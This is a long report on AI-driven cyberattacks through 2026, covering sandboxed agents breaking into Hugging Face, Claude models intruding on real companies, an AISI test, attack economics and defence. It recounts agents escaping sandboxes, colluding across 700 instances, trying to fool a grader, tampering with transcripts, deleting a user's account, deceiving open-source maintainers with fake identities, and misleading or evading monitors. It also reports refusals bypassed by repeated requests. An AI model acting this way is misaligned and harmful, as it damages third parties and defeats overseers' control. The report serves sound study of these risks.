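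Anthropic could see the requests to Claude and Claude's responses. Operations peaked at several per second, so people can't have been typing each command. That speed is weaker evidence of how much Claude decided for itself, because ordinary software can also send requests that quickly. Anthropic inferred the link to the Chinese state and published no evidence for it. Its report that Claude invented findings is easier to believe, because a company has little reason to make up a fault in its own product.

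### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents got through the same stages with nobody directing them. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

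OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag challenges in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, and a few ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

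OpenAI's technical report gives the main steps:

- On 8 and 9 July, agents got onto the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, the internal store from which they downloaded software.
- On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset.
- On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files. Later that day, they got the servers to run their commands.
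- By 12 July, less than 13 hours after they first ran code on a server, they had administrative access across several groups of machines.

The agents ran commands on 41 production worker machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. No person had chosen the target or approved any of these steps.

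#### How the agents made up for each other's failures

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. When one agent found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced it and posted the method. Hundreds of agents then switched to the attack, and a few began giving the others tasks.

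Each agent needs much less skill when many attack together. Suppose an attack has ten steps and each agent has a 1% chance of solving each step. A single agent would almost never finish. If 700 agents try a step independently, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. If that agent shares its solution, they can all move on to the next step, and the group completes all ten about 99% of the time.

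Agents running the same model often fail at the same things, so the group's real advantage was probably smaller. Still, METR judged that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents joined experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the test, because the results would help the others.

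#### Days of work on a check that did not exist

The attack was unlikely to help the agents with their tests. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had been told to use could not reveal the flag. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs have this problem.

Within hours, the agents worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could calculate the correct ones without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed a grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI had not set up that check, so METR believes the agents could have passed by submitting calculated flags.

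Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. One leading coordinator also sent other agents to check whether Hugging Face hosted the programs used in the test, but they found no connection. After Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, one of them misread the error message as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

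These agents had found new flaws in widely used software and broken into a well-known technology company, but they were much worse at testing the assumption that all this work depended on.

#### How the defenders responded

Unlike AISI's test networks, Hugging Face had defenders. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, revealed the break-in by connecting suspicious events, but the agents had already reached several internal systems. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

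The agents' many failures both helped and hindered the defence, because a clumsy attack produces more alerts but defenders have to work out which ones matter. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that thousands of failed attempts had hidden the path that worked.

Hugging Face used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

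OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected them scanning OpenAI's research network, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrative control of a copy of Artifactory. It took that copy offline, blocked the known route to the internet and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet by another route the next day.

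The main stages of the attack are well established, because Hugging Face and OpenAI reconstructed them from separate records, but accounts of what particular agents were trying to do are less certain. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Those agents made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. The attacking agents had also tampered with small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts.

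### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026.

All four happened during capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude could attack.

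In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off the machine it was supposed to attack. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the command for quitting didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it got into a machine belonging to an unrelated third party, found a password in a file and used it to gain administrative access.

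Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model had taken about 1,800 actions on the intended target without finding the flag. It then found the real company's website and downloaded its users' email addresses in fewer than 50 actions. It later deleted a user's account. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the challenge.

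The real company was evidently much easier to break into than the exercise, so a model that fails on a difficult test network may still be able to break into some real organisations. According to Anthropic, the models in the three incidents it reported in July used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by then had not noticed the intrusions.

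Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. It took more than a thousand actions trying to set up an account, because it needed an email address and many email providers required a phone number. Within an hour of the package's publication, 15 outside systems installed it. They probably all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One system exposed its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's database.

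Mythos 5 therefore had far more trouble with registration forms than with a security company's systems. It got past the forms without human help by trying repeatedly until it found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

The last incident involved an internal research model at Anthropic. The exercise shut down the model's target after 24 hours, so the model searched for it, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a neighbouring company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company as real. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

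### The UK institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test of seven models in late July 2026. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters for hacking requests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

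That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities to support its proposal and sent some people harmful files. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left notes for other agents, and some of them found and used the accounts it had created.

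The agent appears to have chosen the wrong project. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), indicates that it mistook the project for part of the exercise. If the agent had succeeded, it would have compromised a real program without getting any closer to the flag.

None of the attacks achieved its aim, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A human maintainer refused to approve the code. Another person suspected the code was malicious and opened it on an isolated machine, which the agent briefly gained access to. AISI noticed the agent because it was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

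AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attacks, and that vigilance might not stop a more capable agent. Deceiving people was one of this agent's main methods, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would have done against software alone.

### Skill, values or test design

A model may attack the wrong target because it can't tell that the target is real, because it doesn't care enough, or because the people running the test gave it a misleading task. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mostly to the test design, since Claude had been told that it had no internet access. In September, the company withdrew that interpretation and concluded that the models had explained away evidence that conflicted with their plans and had acted recklessly.

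Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. It took the responses the model had received during the incident and showed them to separate copies, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence of a real system in only 1% of its actions. So it could recognise a real system but didn't do so reliably during the attack.

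Anthropic also edited the records of two incidents and reran the models from a point shortly before a harmful step. The table shows how often the models went ahead. The figures for Opus 4.7 include runs in which it only read pages on the real company's site.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Runs in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the internet was real | about 45% |
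| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction forbidding access | 0% |

With the extra evidence, Mythos 5's output mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the model went ahead just as often, so a failure to recognise the target can't explain its behaviour. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real and treated its actions as permitted, so only information about permission changed what it did.

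Some of the problem looks like a weakness on long tasks. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could attack, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. Models may therefore follow a limit at the start of a job and disregard it later, even if they understood it.

The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence of a problem with values. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined it to help the other agents cheat, so more accurate judgement about what was real would not have stopped them.

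Training can also change this behaviour. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on more exercises designed to teach it limits, including impossible tasks where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. On a 1-to-10 scale of how biased its reasoning was, that version had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they would make the model lazy, but it now considers that decision a mistake.

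Several commentators put more of the blame on the testers. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier concluded from AISI's published instructions that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. Willison was not surprised by the attacks, since AISI had provided internet access and turned off the filters. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar described the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as failures of containment more than signs of a new kind of attacker.

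Better isolation would probably have prevented the intrusions at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the task couldn't be solved within the rules, but AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

Models also behave very differently under similar conditions, which test design can't explain. Anthropic built a simulated challenge that could only be solved by going out of bounds, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rate was 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates don't predict behaviour on the real internet, because the newer models took such actions only when they had correctly said that the environment was fake.

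A model's mistaken reasoning can mislead its monitors too. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half of them.

### What a human operator adds

A model that is careless about permission is more useful to a criminal, who wants it to attack real targets. But poor judgement about which target to attack can still waste the criminal's time. An attacker who wanted data from one company would have gained nothing from Opus 4.7's break-in at another company with a similar name, and the break-in might have alerted the police.

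A person can easily correct that kind of mistake by naming the target. Anthropic's research model used about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. A person running an attack could answer that question in one sentence. In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved each major step, so Claude did not have to make these decisions.

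Invented findings are harder to deal with, because the operator doesn't know which ones are false. Someone has to test them, which takes more time as the number of targets grows. But software can do some of this work, such as checking whether a stolen password opens an account. The need for a human checker in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that later attacks will need one.

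## When AI-driven attacks become practical

An AI-driven attack is practical only if several conditions hold. A model, a person or ordinary software has to be able to carry out each necessary stage. The attacker's potential gain has to justify the cost and the risk of detection. The attacker also needs access to a capable model, and the models that did best in tests come with restrictions.

A simple formula combines cost and risk. Suppose an attack succeeds with chance p, and success is worth V to the attacker. Running it costs C. With chance d, defenders detect it and the attacker loses L, for example in servers and accounts. On average, the attack pays if

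pV > C + dL

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy test network cost $168. Suppose an attack costs the same, success is worth $10,000, and the attacker has a 50% chance of losing $4,000. The attack's expected cost is then $2,168. It isn't worth running with a 19% chance of success, which would earn $1,900 on average, but it is worth running with an 86% chance, which would earn $8,600.

All these numbers except the $168 are invented, but they illustrate how little the price of the model may matter. Halving it would save the attacker $84, and lowering the chance of detection from 50% to 48% would save almost as much. An attack can also become practical for a spy agency long before it does for an ordinary criminal, because the agency may put a very high value on one target and lose little if someone notices.

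### One weak stage

Suppose an attack has six stages, all of which must succeed, and success at one doesn't affect the others. A model succeeds at five of the stages 99% of the time and at the sixth 20% of the time. Its chance of completing the attack is

0.99⁵ × 0.20 ≈ 19%

The table shows what happens as the weak stage improves and the other five stay the same.

| Success at the weak stage | Average over six stages | Chance of completing the attack |
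|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 19% |
| 50% | 91% | 48% |
| 90% | 98% | 86% |
| 99% | 99% | 94% |

Between the first and third rows, the average rises by about 12 points and the chance of a complete attack more than quadruples. Someone tracking only the average would see a slight improvement in an already strong model. Tracking progress on the other stages would be just as uninformative, because raising one from 99% to 100% increases the chance of a complete attack by only 0.2 points.

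A jagged profile gives the target some protection. If the model had the same 86% average success rate but was equally good at every stage, it would complete the attack 40% of the time instead of 19%. But that protection depends on weakness at a single stage, which one new model can fix.

Scores from short tests can't be used directly in this formula. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 85% in Irregular's challenges, which multiply to 80%, but it never succeeded on Zero Energy. Evaluators therefore have to measure each stage on a target like the one they are worried about.

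AI-driven attacks can become practical before a model can do every stage, because a person can do the stage where the model is weak. If the person succeeds at that stage 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 86% of the time, even though the model's own score is still 20%. The person's time then limits the number of attacks. Someone who spends half an hour on each target can handle 16 in an eight-hour day. Software that does the weak stage instead doesn't have this limit. In the Incalmo experiments of 2025, it raised a model's successes from 3 to 37 out of 40 networks.

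How much a person can help an AI agent carry out an attack depends on which stage the agent does badly. Almost anyone can tell an agent which company to attack, but few people can write an exploit for a new flaw, and those who can may not need the AI. AI-driven attacks therefore become practical before a model can complete one alone, but how long before depends on which skill the model lacks.

### The judgement of February 2026

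The *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that fully autonomous attacks were still limited because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people (quoted in TechInformed, a technology news site). In the research behind this judgement, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation and failed to recover from simple errors. The report also said that nobody had reported an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish.

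This was a fair reading of the evidence, which dated from before December 2025. Even Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the report, completed an average of half the steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. But Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in April. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed it, and the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

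A model that fails three or four times in ten isn't reliable, so those results weakened the February judgement but didn't overturn it. Zero Energy overturned it for networks that nobody is watching, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The judgement may still hold when a security team is responding, because AISI has not yet shown that the newest models can do the same under those conditions.

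The July intrusion at Hugging Face was also the first reported autonomous attack. It was poor evidence that criminals could do the same, because it involved hundreds of agents, mostly running an unreleased model, and OpenAI paid for the computing.

The February judgement was also less reassuring than it sounded, because it covered only attacks carried out without people. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find flaws and develop exploits with less expertise.

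### Safeguards and restricted access

AISI tested the Astra models without the cyber safeguards that apply to customers. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and developers. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs separate classifiers that look for abuse, and investigates suspicious accounts. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

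Whether 8.5% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If ten versions of a request each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. But a long attack needs many answers, and failed attempts leave a record. OpenAI makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk. It also improved its safeguards' ability to consider several conversations together, which should make it harder to hide an attack by splitting it into harmless-looking tasks, as the spies who used Claude did in 2025.

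These protections also hinder defenders. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work. Hugging Face had already faced this problem when commercial models refused to analyse the logs of the attack on it.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its permissions, but this safeguard has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, and that it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, so this weakness matters most if someone tells the model to evade its monitors.

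### Developers' thresholds

Developers decide when to add such protections partly by setting capability thresholds in advance. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must take certain precautions. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework of this kind in 2025, but found little real-world evidence of how well the frameworks work.

OpenAI's framework has two relevant cyber thresholds, "High" and the more serious "Critical". OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and kept GPT-5.6 Sol at that level. In August, it said it could not rule out that the upcoming Astra model was Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that the model was. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating when it launched in November.

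A model can qualify as Critical by exploiting zero-days in many well-protected systems, and the evidence OpenAI published in September was mostly about this skill. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system that together turned an ordinary user account into an administrator's. These results are impressive evidence of skill, but they cover one browser and one operating system rather than many systems, so the rating involves some extrapolation.

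Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and must build an exploit for it. All 41 flaws were public, so Astra might have seen solutions during training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on flaws from those three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

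The newer flaws may be harder, so the drop doesn't show how much of the perfect score came from memory. The 39% figure matters more to an attacker, because many organisations have not yet fixed recent flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find.

OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the Critical threshold. The company first delayed parts of its development, isolated its systems more strictly and strengthened the safeguards, then judged the remaining risk acceptable. Outside tests are valuable because OpenAI set the threshold, interpreted the evidence and had a commercial interest in the outcome. Those tests don't fully agree, since Irregular found in September that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

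A Critical rating describes what a model can do with the right tools and access. It does not measure whether a particular attacker has that access or would escape detection, so an attack may be practical before a model reaches the threshold or remain impractical after it does.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Restrictions on closed models matter less once an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has similar skills. Its developer can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies, and can't take those copies back. Users can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

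In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate in October.

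Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July, shows why a single figure can mislead. In UK AISI / CAISI tests, it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. One success in ten is weak evidence, since a model with a 2% success rate would succeed at least once in about 18% of ten-attempt tests. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had reached five months earlier.

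Kimi K3 was further behind at building exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker who relied on Kimi K3 might therefore get through a network full of known weaknesses but fail at the first stage that required a new exploit.

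Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the model's files. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

If open-weight models keep trailing by the measured four to seven months, one comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September, would arrive roughly between January and April 2027, and one comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. These dates could easily be too early, because AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps of Mythos Preview and later models.

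#### What a run costs

AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on its test networks would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who wants to keep the work private would need powerful computers, which could cost much more.

For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra runs would probably not make up for its weaker skills, because it made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated runs tend to get stuck in the same places. A cheap model is most useful for work it does reliably. On short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

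An attacker could therefore use a cheap model for the easy stages and pay for a stronger model or a person only where needed. Even the expensive option looks affordable compared with the possible gains. If only 19% of attempts succeeded, the $168 median cost for Zero Energy would rise to about $880 per success, assuming the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures.

### Whether tests overstate the risk

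Attackers may not use an ability that a model shows in tests, because many already succeed with simpler methods. A model that finds zero-days adds little to an attack that begins with a stolen password. In the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, 33% began with a software exploit, 16% with stolen credentials and 14% with phishing, according to TechInformed.

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly supported this view. Software makers issued fixes at a record rate after June, but attacks had not risen to match by late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In early November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws coming to light (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

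Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks carried out with agent software built for authorised security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that attackers combined this software with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

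The two findings are compatible. The NCSC stressed that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new abilities. AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Sceptics are therefore right that zero-day skills had not yet changed much, but attackers can do damage without them. Some of the rise may also reflect defenders getting better at recognising AI tools.

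The conditions on Zero Energy are another reason for caution. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions besides the lack of a security team. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The systems lacked fixes from September 2026 onwards, and the models had to achieve only one narrow goal. The simulated company ran everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services.

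Other differences made the test harder than a real attack. Real networks have old, neglected systems and employees an attacker can deceive, but Zero Energy had neither. The models also worked without a human operator, and AISI didn't measure how much they could help one. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). On balance, the test probably overstates the danger to an organisation with a good security team, and may understate it for one with old systems and nobody monitoring its network.

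#### The National Cyber Security Centre's warning

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published the results, arguing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies reports that the agency considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The NCSC wants organisations to take whatever they can off the public internet, replace systems they can't maintain and patch the rest within hours.

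The NCSC thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest AI models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. It also expects that defenders could detect such attacks, and that open models will probably have comparable skills during 2027. It does not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

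These claims fit the test results well. But detection helps only if somebody acts on it, and two of the organisations that Claude models accidentally broke into had not noticed the intrusions. The agency's longer forecasts rest on less evidence. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That could be right, but it depends on what attackers choose to do, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals.

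### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes three uses: making systems more secure, detecting and investigating attacks, and automating the response. Some of this is already happening on a large scale. The developers of Linux, which runs most internet servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month, according to Martin.

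AI systems could find and repair flaws before the current generation of models. TechInformed reports that AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and fixed 43 in the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency.

Because one weak stage limits the whole attack, defenders can sharply reduce its chance of success by making a single stage much harder. An attacker with a 99% chance at each of six stages completes the attack 94% of the time. If a defence lowers the chance at one stage to 20%, the overall chance falls to 19%, even with the other five stages unchanged.

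However, the attacker may have several ways in. If a network has five, each with an independent 19% chance of working, at least one works about 65% of the time. Closing three of them lowers that to 34%. This is why the NCSC puts so much weight on reducing what an organisation exposes to the internet, which requires no AI.

According to Martin, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. A defender whose agent crashes a server has caused an outage, while an attacker whose agent does so has usually lost only that attempt. Defenders therefore have good reason to make a person approve changes, which takes time.

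Delays matter most when a fix already exists. Suppose attackers need five days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, and a company takes 14 days to install the fix. The company is exposed for nine days. If AI shortens the attackers' work to one day, the company is exposed for 13 days, even if AI also helped the software's maker find the flaw. Defenders therefore benefit from faster discovery only if they also install fixes faster.
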